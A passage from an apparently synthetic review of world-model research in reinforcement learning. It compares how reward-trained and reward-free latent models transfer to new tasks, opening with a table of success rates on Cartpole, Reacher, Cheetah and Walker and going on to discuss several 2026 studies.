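| Cartpole | 99% | 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Reacher | 85% | 96% | 26% | 20% |
| Cheetah | 61% | 64% | 27% | 20% |
| Walker | 27% | 31% | 30% | 20% |

Leaving out reward did not by itself make a model reusable. The full world model had to pass its predictions through a bottleneck of eight numbers, and its estimates of the differences between actions were less accurate than assuming no differences at all. The model that predicted only those differences did much better on the first three tasks, but it needs a simulator that can restart from the same state for every action, which a real robot doesn't have.

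The reward-trained model transferred well because a new reward would normally be a combination of its 32 training rewards, since each reward was a weighted sum of at most 24 body measurements. A model trained on a single reward doesn't have this advantage. The test rewards also never depended on the added numbers, so Chen and colleagues didn't test transfer to a goal that depends on a former distractor.

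In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot infers its reward from demonstrations and keeps revising it while the model is still learning. When reward and value errors also trained the encoder, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs, and the total number of successes fell by more than half. Without those gradients, the model could still predict the reward in a real block-pushing task, though only modestly well. This is direct evidence that a reward gradient can do harm when the reward is unstable, but a reward that a designer changes once may not cause the same problem.

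Even if a latent state contains everything a new task needs, its reward predictor may be outdated. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, point out that reusing a model like Dreamer usually requires training a new reward predictor on new or relabelled data. They propose a version of DreamerV3 that predicts named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, then calculates the reward from those alone, so a user can replace the reward formula without retraining the world model. In the corridor, this would work only if someone had included the ball's position among the properties and the model had learned to predict it correctly.

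The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) finds the strongest evidence for learning without reward and adapting later in experiments with two separate stages and a fixed reward in the second. These experiments don't test repeated changes in the task or the environment. Changes to the environment may be harder to handle than changes to the task. *CausalDreamer* (2026) separates reward-relevant from reward-irrelevant content in its latent state. It averaged a normalised score of 0.307 on six altered tasks, compared with 0.246 for the pretrained model. On four tasks in new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than a random policy.

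None of these studies trains matched image-based world models with and without a task reward and then makes the former distractor the goal of a new task. That comparison would measure how much return an agent loses when its model has discarded the distractor, and how quickly it can learn to represent the distractor again.
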